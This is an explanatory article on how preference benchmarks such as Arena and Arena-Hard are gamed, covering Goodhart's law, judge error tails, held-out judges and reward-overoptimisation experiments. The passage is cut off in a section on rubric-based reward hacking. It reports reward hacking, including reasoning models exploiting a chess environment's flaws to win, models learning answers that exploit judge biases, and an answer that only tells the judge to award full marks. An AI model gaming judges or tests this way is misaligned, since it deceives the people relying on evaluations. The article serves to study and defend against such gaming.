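# Gaming of preference benchmarks and the case for judge-robust evaluation

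## How preference benchmarks work and how they are gamed

A preference benchmark scores an AI model by how often a judge prefers its answers to another model's, or by how highly the judge rates them. The judge can be a person, a large language model (LLM) following written instructions, or a smaller model trained to output a score. AI companies cite the resulting rankings, and a clear lead can influence which version of a model they release. This gives them a reason to raise the score, even by methods that don't improve the answers. Raising the score without a matching improvement in quality is called gaming, whether or not it is intentional.

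Preference benchmarks exist because much of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key. A program can't mark a scene from a fantasy novel or a business case for a consulting contract as easily as a multiple-choice exam. People have requested both on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a public leaderboard built on users' votes. When it opened in spring 2023, Arena gave this difficulty as its reason for relying on human comparisons. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024), the paper that describes the platform, adds that fixed question sets can leak into training data, and that for many complex tasks a right answer is hard or even impossible to establish. Voters compare two answers instead of scoring each out of ten, because it is hard to get many different people to apply the same scale.

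### One prompt through two benchmarks

*Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, includes a sample prompt asking for five suggestions on how to write software with fewer bugs. When a visitor types that prompt into Arena, the platform draws two models to answer it. The answers appear side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can keep chatting with both before pressing one of four buttons, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists as A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast with the names showing do not count towards the ranking. Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations that mentioned a model or its maker, since voters who know which company's model wrote an answer may vote for the company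 rather than the answer.

Now suppose the same request were one of the 500 prompts in Arena-Hard, an automatic benchmark. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The model under test and a fixed baseline model (an early GPT-4 in the original version) each write an answer. The LLM judge, a later GPT-4, first writes its own reply to the prompt, then reasons step by step about the two answers and records its preference on a five-point scale. It judges each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, because a judge may favour whichever answer comes first. That makes 1,000 judgments per model, which the benchmark converts into a win rate against the baseline. No person reads the advice about bugs, and nothing in the procedure checks whether it works. The benchmark uses an LLM judge because human preferences are expensive to collect and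 the judge approximates them on demand.

The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes MT-Bench, from 2023, as a set of open-ended questions that test multi-turn conversation and instruction following, with models such as GPT-4 as the judge. AlpacaEval, from the same year, is another fixed question set on which GPT-4 judges answers in place of human raters. Arena-Hard followed in 2024, with difficult prompts taken from Arena's own users. Feuer and colleagues observed that, by the end of that year, many papers on new training methods reported results on these three benchmarks and little else.

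Arena's text leaderboard held 9,241,799 votes on 427 models on 22 November 2026 (Arena, 2026), up from about 240,000 votes on some 50 models in January 2024. Arena has separate boards for web development, search, documents, images and video. Other groups have copied the format for specialised work. *DSArena* (2026), which collects blind votes on complete data-science reports, names Copilot Arena for code completions inside a programmer's editor and SciArena for scientific questions that need answers from the literature. Arena no longer relies only on votes. In June 2026 it launched Agent Arena, which ranks models on behavioural signals such as whether users download the files an agent produces or make it try again (Arena, *Leaderboard Changelog*).

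### From votes to ratings

The obvious way to rank models is to average each one's win rate, but this treats a win over a weak opponent as equal to a win over a strong one. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Each model gets a single number, its rating R, and the gap between two ratings fixes the chance that one model beats the other:

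$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

For a model with a 100-point lead, the exponent is −100/400 = −0.25. Ten to that power is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is about 0.64, so voters should prefer its answer 64% of the time. A 200-point lead gives 76%. The scale comes from chess ratings, which Arpad Elo devised so that 200 points would mean roughly a 75% chance of winning, according to course notes in the University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024). Small leads mean very little on this scale. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon topped the text board by seven points, which implies a 51% win rate against the second-place model.

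A program finds the ratings under which the recorded votes would have been most probable, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. Only gaps between ratings matter, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Arena describes the last step (multiply by 400, add 1,000) as purely cosmetic. Chiang and colleagues write the formula with e in place of 10, which can mislead anyone recalculating the ratings, because multiplying those coefficients by 400 would make a 100-point lead worth only 56%. The version above uses base 10 and a scale of 400, as does the blogger realcwl's explanation of Arena's fit.

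Until December 2023 the site used the Elo procedure, which updates ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. This suits chess players, whose skill changes over time. LMSYS then switched to Bradley-Terry, under which the order of the votes makes no difference, pointing out that most released models stay the same.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) spells out the assumptions behind the method. One is unbiased sampling, which means the votes behind a rating must be a fair sample of how the model performs. Showing some pairs of models more often than others need not violate this assumption, because the fit can reweight the votes to compensate. However, discarding results after seeing them biases the sample. If a developer enters several versions of a model and publishes only the best score, reweighting the remaining votes will not reveal that the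 score was the highest of several.

Strength also has to be transitive. If A beats B and B beats C, the ratings imply that A beats C, even if A and C have never been compared. This can fail when models are good at different things. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of task, where model B beat model D 90% of the time on one kind and 20% on the other. When they retired D halfway through, just as the mix of tasks shifted, the final ranking of the four differed from the ranking with D left in. Finally, the comparisons must form one connected network. If two groups of models are never compared with each other, or if one group wins every comparison between them, no finite set of ratings fits the votes best.

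Chiang and colleagues note that the confidence intervals can remain valid even when the Bradley-Terry formula describes the votes imperfectly. However, the intervals measure how precisely the votes determine the ratings, not whether the votes track quality.

### Goodhart's law

The standard warning about such measures comes from monetary policy. In a 1975 paper for the Reserve Bank of Australia, Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". He had in mind the link between the money supply and national income. Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement*, a profile of Goodhart, traces the more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

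The original version of Goodhart's law is more useful here because it is limited to the claim that a relationship between two things tends to collapse. In a first-person account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart explains that central banks in the early 1970s each targeted the measure of money that had tracked incomes most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart adds that he meant the remark as a joke and based it on limited observation. It is therefore a rule of thumb and doesn't predict how fast or how far a measure will fail.

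A preference benchmark uses a score as a proxy for answer quality, on the assumption that answers judges prefer tend to be better. There is decent evidence for this. Chiang and colleagues found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters, and Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard and Arena's human rankings. Feuer and colleagues found a weaker correlation of 0.81 when they compared only eight leading models, so the figure depends on which models are included. Developers adopt a benchmark partly because of numbers like these. But the numbers describe the answers models were giving when the comparisons were made, and those answers change when developers optimize for the score.

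### Noise, fixed bias and gameability

The discrepancy is the difference between the proxy and the goal for a given answer or model. It can have several causes, which require different remedies.

Some of the difference between leaderboard scores is random noise. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model on Arena, without telling the organisers, and the copies scored 1069 and 1052. Four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. More votes narrow these margins. In the sample output of *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source rating code, the top model's 95% interval is about 13 points wide, and that of an earlier preview of the same model is about 32.

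More votes do not correct a bias that always pushes in the same direction. In 2026 Arena began to turn some one-model chats into battles between two models. It found that voters in these battles favored the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat. In May it added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry fit to estimate and remove its effect. This correction works as long as the bias stays constant and someone has thought to look for it.

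Gameability is the extent to which a developer can enlarge the discrepancy by changing the model. A bias towards long or heavily formatted answers is gameable, whereas a bias towards the left-hand answer hardly is, because the platform decides which answer appears on the left. Suppose an LLM judge gives a small bonus to any answer with headings and bullet points. While all models format their answers about equally, the bonus cancels out in every comparison, and a check of the judge against human raters may find nothing wrong. If one developer then trains a model to put headings on everything, the ranking becomes wrong, even though the judge and its measured agreement with people on ordinary answers have not changed. High agreement with people therefore cannot establish that a judge is safe to optimise against, because it is an average over answers that nobody had optimised for that judge.

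### Three routes to a higher score

Near the end of development, a company usually has several candidate versions of a model, and it can test them all and release the one that scores best. Part of the gain may be real, if the judge picks out the better model, and the rest is luck. If a company tested ten identical copies, the best-scoring copy would land about 16 points above its true rating on average, assuming the margins from the experiment above are 95% intervals around normally distributed errors. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release by internal measures. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models ranked between them. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allows developers to test multiple unreleased variants anonymously.

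A developer can also game a benchmark by training a model to score higher with a particular judge, called the training judge. Another method is to train on the prompts and conversations that the benchmark collects. Singh and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Cohere, tried this with a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. They trained it three times with the same training budget and varied only the share of Arena data in the mix. An LLM judge then compared each version with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the Arena-Hard prompts.

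| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overfitting to Arena. They may well be right, but MMLU is a weak check, because a model could become much more helpful in conversation without learning new facts, and its MMLU score would not reflect the improvement. A better check would be to have the same answers scored by a held-out judge, one whose scores played no part in training or selection.

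The remaining route is to tailor answers to the features the judge rewards. Feuer and colleagues discuss a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters that ranked above GPT-4 on Arena-Hard. They attribute its ranking to its verbose, didactic and blandly polite replies to every prompt. Training against a judge can produce the same habits without anyone planning it, so the routes overlap in practice. A developer who then picks the best-scoring variant strengthens the effect.

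### What judge-robust means

An evaluation is judge-robust if its score still tracks quality after models have been optimised against its judge. To test for this, evaluators deliberately select or train models to raise the score, then check whether an independent measure of quality rises with it. That measure might be a held-out judge, careful human ratings, or the result of a task that the answer was supposed to help with. Each of these is also a proxy, because preference benchmarks are used where there is no answer key.

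Robustness is a matter of degree. An evaluation might remain reliable when a developer picks the best of five variants but fail when a developer trains on the same judge for thousands of steps. It might also keep tracking factual accuracy long after it stops tracking whether answers are a sensible length. A claim that a benchmark is robust therefore means little without the amount and kind of pressure it withstood. Replacing the judge with a test that flattery and padding cannot influence, such as a multiple-choice exam, does not count as robustness, because the exam would no longer measure whether advice about software bugs helped the person who asked.

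## What theory says happens when a score is optimised

Goodhart's law doesn't explain how a score stops reflecting quality, and the consequences depend on how it happens. In some cases the best-scoring answer is only slightly worse than its score suggests, while in others raising the score further makes the answers worse.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms behind such failures: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

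In the regressional mechanism, selecting on a noisy score means selecting partly for the noise, so luck helps decide which of ten variants ranks first on Arena. Manheim and Garrabrant call this mechanism the most fundamental of the four because it affects every imperfect measure.

The extremal mechanism appears when a relationship that holds for ordinary answers fails for unusual ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in a scoring model's training data, the model may learn too simple a rule and keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe cases where the relationship itself changes beyond some point. On Arena, voters might read short answers carefully but skim very long ones, so that votes on long answers depend mostly on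 how they look.

The causal mechanism involves features that accompany quality but don't cause it. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a judge may come to reward length. Picking the longer of two existing answers will then often yield the more informative one, but training a model to write more may just add words. In the extreme case, someone changes the measurement directly, as when a teacher alters grades or someone casts fake votes on a voting leaderboard.

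In the adversarial mechanism, someone with a different goal responds to the choice of measure. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the cobra effect, named after a supposed colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people in India to breed the snakes. A leaderboard creates a similar incentive when a high rank brings publicity. Developers can seek that rank by exploiting noise, extreme answers or misleading features, so this mechanism overlaps with the other three.

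*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category, and that the regressional effect doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. Both objections seem fair. A company that releases the luckiest of ten variants may have mistaken luck for quality, or it may have wanted only the top rank, and the scores would look the same either way. Still, the categories help in choosing a remedy, since collecting more votes reduces noise but doesn't remove the advantage of padded answers.

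The adversary could also be the model. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a judge strategically, and warned that their results might not extend to models that could. Models have since become more capable of this. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites a test in which reasoning models had to beat a chess engine and often exploited flaws in the chess environment to register a win.

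### Ordinary noise exaggerates quality

The simplest mathematical model treats a score M as the sum of the quality G and a discrepancy D:

$$M = G + D$$

Suppose G and D are independent, follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions and average zero. The best straight-line prediction of quality from the score has a slope of Cov(G, M)/Var(M), where the covariance measures how far two quantities vary together. Since D is independent of G, the covariance is just Var(G), and the variance of the score is Var(G) + Var(D). For normal variables, this straight line is also the exact average:

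$$E[G \mid M = m] = m\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(D)}$$

If quality has a variance of 1 and the discrepancy has a variance of 0.5, an answer that scores 3 has an expected quality of 2, and one that scores 6 has an expected quality of 4. Both scores overstate expected quality, but a higher score still means a better answer on average.

Selecting from more answers widens the gap between score and quality, but quality still rises. In this example, the best of 10 answers has an average score of about 1.9 and an average quality of about 1.3. For the best of 1,000, the figures are about 4.0 and 2.6. Gao and colleagues conclude that noise of this kind can never make quality fall as the score rises. Quality did eventually fall in their experiments, so something other than this noise must have caused the decline.

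Even in this harmless case, the score looks less reliable near the top. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that for normal distributions, the correlation between score and quality among the highest-scoring answers goes to zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. If the correlation is 0.9 across all answers, it is about 0.54 in the top 1% and 0.43 in the top 0.01%. Answers that all score well differ less in quality, so noise accounts for more of the differences in their scores. This may also partly explain why Arena-Hard's agreement with Arena looked weaker when Feuer and colleagues compared only eight leading models. A low correlation at the top of a leaderboard is therefore weak evidence of gaming.

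### Rare but very large errors

The outcome can be quite different when a judge occasionally makes an enormous error. The important property is the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how fast the probability of an error shrinks as the error gets larger. It shrinks very fast in a normal distribution but slowly in a power law, where huge errors are uncommon but not negligible.

Suppose a developer keeps only answers above some score. If the threshold is 12, an answer of quality 1 needs an error of at least 11 in its favour to pass, and an answer of quality 0 needs one of at least 12. The table shows how many times more likely the better answer is to pass under illustrative error distributions: a normal with a standard deviation of 1, an exponential with a mean of 1, and a power law in which doubling the size of an error makes it about 5.7 times rarer.

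| Score needed | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 290 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 108,000 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

As the threshold gets stricter, the better answer's advantage grows if errors are normally distributed and stays the same if they are exponentially distributed. If errors follow a power law, the advantage fades, because an error of 12 is hardly rarer than an error of 11. With such errors and a very strict threshold, the answers that pass are close to a random draw from the pool.

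El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove this pattern for quality spread evenly between 0 and 1. With an exponential discrepancy, expected quality rises and then levels off. With a power law, it rises, then falls sharply to its starting level. During the fall, score and quality become negatively correlated among the top answers, because large power-law errors tend to exceed the threshold by a wide margin. Under the power law in the table, errors above a given value exceed it by two-thirds of that value on average. To pass a threshold of 3, an answer of quality 0 needs an error of at least 3, so the answers of that quality that pass score 5 on average. An answer of quality 1 needs an error of at least 2, so those that pass average 4.3, which is lower than the average for the worse answers.

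El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective one can safely be when quality is bounded and errors follow a power law. If the overall correlation is 0.9, selecting less than about the top half may be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1%, as a developer does when picking the best of 100 variants, would take a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors were normally distributed, however, a correlation of 0.9 would be fine at any level of selection. The correlation on ordinary answers is not enough to tell which situation applies.

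The tail of quality also matters. If both quality and discrepancy follow power laws and quality has the thicker tail, the highest scores belong mostly to excellent answers, and the correlation between score and quality approaches 1 among them. If the discrepancy has the thicker tail, that correlation turns negative, though possibly only under extreme selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, where the discrepancy was very small overall, the correlation turned negative when selection reached about one answer in four million.

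*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves results that do not depend on one particular curve, though it still assumes that quality and error are independent. If the error has a sufficiently thicker tail than quality, selecting for ever-higher scores brings expected quality back to the average of the pool. If the error's tail is very thin and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit.

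If a score's error is independent of answer quality, keeping only answers above a threshold does no worse on average than picking at random, because a better answer is at least as likely to pass. Selection may still waste effort or undo earlier gains.

### When bad answers attract the largest errors

Independence would require a judge to make the same errors on good and bad answers, which is unlikely. For instance, a judge that can't check citations will overrate invented ones, and invented citations make an answer worse.

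*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption and defines four possible outcomes. The examples in the last column come from the paper's comparison of its results with earlier ones.

| Outcome | What happens as the score rises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | The score stays informative and quality approaches its maximum | Thick-tailed quality with an independent, thin-tailed discrepancy |
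| Benign | The correlation at the top goes to zero, but quality still approaches its maximum | Normal quality and discrepancy |
| Weak | Expected quality stays below some level short of its maximum | Thin-tailed quality with an independent, thick-tailed discrepancy |
| Strong | Expected quality falls to its minimum | Thin-tailed quality with a thick-tailed discrepancy that is largest for bad answers |

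In the 2024 paper, El-Mhamdi and Hoang define these labels differently, using "weak" for useless optimisation and "strong" for harmful optimisation. Their power-law case, in which quality rises and then falls back to average, is strong by the older definition but weak by the newer one.

If quality and discrepancy are jointly normal, dependence changes less than one might expect. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that for high thresholds m:

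$$E[G \mid M > m] \approx m\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Cov}(G,D)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(D)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(G,D)}$$

They assume that quality varies more than the discrepancy, which keeps the fraction positive, so quality keeps rising with the score. Without that assumption, a strongly negative covariance between quality and the discrepancy could make quality fall. But the numerator is the covariance between quality and score, so such a judge would tend to score worse answers higher from the start, and a basic comparison with human ratings would expose it. A score that works at first and fails later requires some departure from this joint normal model.

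The departure can be small. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers best-of-n selection, where a model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one that the judge scores highest. Suppose the scores of correct answers follow one normal curve and the scores of wrong answers follow another. Correct answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers vary more. Choosing among a few answers then helps, but with enough answers the top score will probably belong to a wrong one. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

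$$n^{*} = e^{\frac{1}{2}(d/s)^2}$$

where d is the lead of correct answers in average score, and s is the amount by which the standard deviation of wrong answers' scores exceeds that of correct ones. Suppose the averages are one point apart and correct answers have a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.25, the formula gives about 3,000 answers. At 1.5 it gives only about 7. The formula indicates a rough scale rather than the exact best n, but it shows how much depends on a property of judges that an accuracy figure doesn't capture.

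In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong case, quality has a minimum of 0 and an average of 1, and the largest errors occur on the worst answers. A real answer that would fit this description is a reply containing only an instruction to the judge to award full marks. At high thresholds, doubling the score required for selection cuts the expected quality of the selected answers to about a quarter with one choice of tail. With a thinner tail, it cuts quality to about an eighth, which is the opposite of the pattern under independence. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed this example to show what is possible, and it isn't evidence of how common such judges are.

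Checking that a judge is right on average at every level of quality would not rule out these failures. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors have zero mean and the same variance at every level, yet expected quality falls without limit because the error's tail is thicker for worse answers. Thin-tailed errors do not rule out failure either. Kwa and colleagues give an example of a judge that scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes normally distributed errors on middling ones, so the highest scores go to middling answers.

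El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards what they have already seen. The measure of user satisfaction underestimates this shift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. But the version with the highest measured satisfaction had a true satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best available version. They present this as a suggestive toy example, not as evidence about real platforms.

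### What a held-out judge can reveal

Evaluators can't observe quality directly, so they often compare the training judge with a held-out judge. A simple calculation illustrates what this can achieve. Call the training judge A and the held-out judge B:

$$A = G + S + a \qquad\qquad B = G + S + b$$

S is error that both judges share, such as a bias towards confident answers, while a and b are errors specific to each judge. Suppose quality and these three errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. Quality has a variance of 1, and each error has a variance of 0.25.

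Suppose a developer finds an answer that A scores 3. The variance of A's scores is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, and on average each part contributes to the score of 3 in proportion to its variance. Quality therefore contributes 3 × 1/1.5 = 2, while shared error and A's own error contribute 0.5 each. B's own error did not affect the selection, so it still averages zero, and B's expected score is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5.

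The training judge overstates the quality of this answer by 1 point and the held-out judge overstates it by 0.5. Using the held-out judge therefore removes half of the inflation, and the other half remains because it comes from error the judges share. If the judges have more in common, so that the shared error has a variance of 0.45 and each judge's own error has a variance of 0.05, expected quality is still 2, but the held-out judge's expected score rises to 2.9. The two judges then nearly agree, and almost all of the inflation goes unnoticed. Under these assumptions, the drop in score from the training judge to the held-out judge is a lower bound on the inflation.

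Adding more held-out judges with the same shared error would make the estimate of 2.5 more precise without bringing it closer to 2. A judge panel helps more if the developer uses it to select answers. In the original example, the answer selected from 100 has an expected quality of 2.05 when one judge selects, 2.24 when a very large panel does, and 2.51 when the judge is perfect. Real panels may gain less than their size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that errors overlapped so much that nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that shared errors also raise weak models' scores, since a judge may mark a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

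How a panel combines its scores matters too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that the average of several measures is as thick-tailed as the thickest-tailed of them, so one judge's enormous error can still decide the result. Robust statistical methods, of which the median is the simplest, limit the influence of a single judge but can't correct an error that most of the panel makes.

The two equations also show why collecting more scores can't solve the problem. Quality and shared error appear only as the sum G + S, so the scores would look the same if the shared error were zero and quality varied more. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves more generally that, without further assumptions, judges' scores alone can't identify an error that all the judges share and that varies from answer to answer. Separating quality from shared error requires outside information about quality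 or about the judges. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tries using information about the judges, and reports that models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, can sometimes reveal errors on which the models agree.

The difference between shared and separate errors matters more when the errors have thick tails. If only A's own error has a thick tail, answers with extreme scores from A will get ordinary scores from B, and the problem is obvious. If the shared error has the thick tail, both scores keep climbing while quality falls back towards average, so a held-out judge would appear to confirm the improvement.

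### Training creates new kinds of answers

Most of these results describe selection from a fixed pool of answers, as in best-of-n. Best-of-n can make any answer at most n times as common, so an answer that a model would write once in a billion attempts will appear at most once in a million under best-of-1,000. Training has no such limit. After enough steps, a model may mostly write answers that it would almost never have written before, and measurements of the judge's errors on the original pool may not apply to them. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), high scores go with real quality early in training, but later the model can start to produce unfamiliar kinds of answers whose scores depend mainly on superficial features.

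*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three possible answers. Their qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the judge scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The worst answer gets the highest score because it has a feature that the judge wrongly rewards. Suppose the untrained model gives these answers 50%, 49% and 1% of the time. Average quality is then 0.75, and the correlation between score and quality is about 0.94, which would look excellent in a validation study. Training first shifts the model from the second answer to the best one, and average quality rises to about 0.88. With more optimisation, the model gives the worst answer almost every time, and average quality falls to 0.40.

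All the scores in this example lie between 0 and 1. The votes and five-point scales used in preference benchmarks also have a maximum, so theorems about scores that can rise without limit do not literally apply to them. A maximum score prevents a single huge error from dominating an average, but it doesn't stop a model from learning to produce the same modest error every time.

Developers often try to prevent this by penalising a model for moving away from its starting point, usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same answers. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail if the judge's errors have a thick tail. A model could behave almost exactly as before but occasionally write an answer that gets an enormous, undeserved score. Its average score could then be arbitrarily high, with almost no penalty and no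 real improvement. The theorem shows that such a model exists but leaves open whether training would find it.

Thick tails may not be the main problem in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two scoring models and found mostly thin tails. When one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, the scores were approximately normally distributed. Yet Gao and colleagues saw quality fall when they optimised against scoring models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, though they acknowledge that a better search might find thick tails. If they are right, a judge that rarely makes huge errors on ordinary answers may still be unsafe to optimise against.

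### Finding out which case applies

Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can know in advance which case applies, because nobody can write the true goal as a formula and so the tail of the discrepancy is also unknown. They consider the strong case a plausible default for general-purpose AI. This goes further than the theorems, which, as they acknowledge, cover specific distributions. Evaluators can also notice that a particular high-scoring answer is bad without having a formula for quality. Still, the argument is a reason not to assume that a judge will remain reliable under more optimisation pressure than anyone has tested.

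To tell which theoretical case a real judge fits, evaluators would need an independent measure of quality for a large set of answers, including many with very high scores. They could then estimate the tail of the discrepancy between score and quality, and check whether scores vary more among bad answers than among good ones. They would compare several judges' mistakes on the same answers to measure shared error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang list estimating the tail of the discrepancy as an open problem, partly because the available samples are often small or biased.

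*Whether or Where?* (2026) attempts something similar for best-of-n. It uses answers of known quality to find where a judge's highest scores stop being reliable, then limits n accordingly. On PPE, a benchmark for models that score answers, the problem occurred mostly in code generation, and the limits improved results on data not used to set them. Each limit applies only to the task, model and judge it was set for, and only within the range tested.

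Random samples are an inefficient way to find rare errors. If careful raters check 300 random answers and find no serious misjudgement, the true rate of serious misjudgements could still be as high as 1%. Even if the rate were only one in a thousand, the candidates in a best-of-1,000 search would include at least one such answer about 63% of the time. Optimising against the judge first and then having people rate the winning answers is more informative. After further training, the raters would need to check a new set of winners, because the model may exploit different errors.

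## Training experiments in which a held-out judge exposes false gains

Researchers can test whether a judge's scores stay reliable by training a model to raise them and having a held-out judge grade the same answers at regular intervals. Both scores usually rise at first. If the training judge's score then keeps climbing while the held-out judge's score stalls or falls, the later gains are probably false.

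*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) relies on the shape of the two score curves rather than the gap between them, because one judge may simply be stricter than the other. If a held-out judge marks every answer 10 points too low, its curve sits 10 points lower throughout but rises and falls at the same steps as an accurate judge's would. A fixed bias therefore can't cause the held-out curve to turn downwards.

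Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this argument doesn't cover a judge whose errors change as the model changes. If the held-out judge marks answers down for length and training makes them longer, the scores it gives could fall even though the answers are no worse. When the two judges' scores diverge, researchers still need to check what changed in the answers.

### Scaling laws for optimising against a judge

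The design goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring the effect with human raters would have taken too many comparisons, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter scoring model. This "gold" model picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller scoring models to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model and tracked how the gold model scored the language model's answers.

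They tried best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. As a common yardstick they used the distance d that the model had moved from its starting point, defined as the square root of the KL divergence. With the gold score R set to zero at the start, two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

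The constants α and β differ between the two methods and between scoring models. Roughly, α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly further optimisation counteracts that rise. For best-of-n with illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β = 2 and returns to its starting level at d = 4. Because d² equals log n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n, the peak corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers, and the return to the starting level corresponds to picking the best of about 24 million. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the gold score returns to its starting level once the model has moved about 2.7 times as far as it had at the peak.

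Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and its predictions were still good when they tested it up to 60,000. Larger scoring models had a smaller β, so quality began to fall only after more optimisation. More training data also helped, although scoring models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Penalising movement away from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping early, since it did not improve the gold score at any given distance from that model.

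The size of the model being optimised mattered less than one might expect, though the comparison covered only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter model started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both reached their highest gold score after moving almost the same distance, with nearly the same gap between training score and gold score.

The reinforcement learning formula also gives a rough value for replacing the judge during training. Suppose developers train a new scoring model on fresh comparisons at k equally spaced points. If each stage covers a distance of d/k and the constants stay the same, the stages add up to

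$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k$$

The last term is the benefit of refreshing the judge. Gao and colleagues derived this result but didn't test it, and they expected it to fail when the stages become very short.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and training judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their own scaling law, which also accounts for the amount of preference data, explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Both studies, though, define quality by the gold model's scores, so if that model gives padded answers higher scores, padding counts as quality.

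### Training against a weak judge and a strong one

Gao's judges gave each answer a single overall score. Developers now often use rubrics for tasks without an answer key. Each prompt has its own list of weighted criteria. An LLM judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This score is easier to inspect because anyone can see which criteria were met.

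In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether using a stronger judge makes the score harder to game. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and science questions. For each subject, they ran the training twice with otherwise identical settings, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger and more expensive GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which played no part in training, graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

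To measure gaming, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the model had just learned to satisfy. Every 25 training steps they calculated an exploitation rate:

$$\text{Exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

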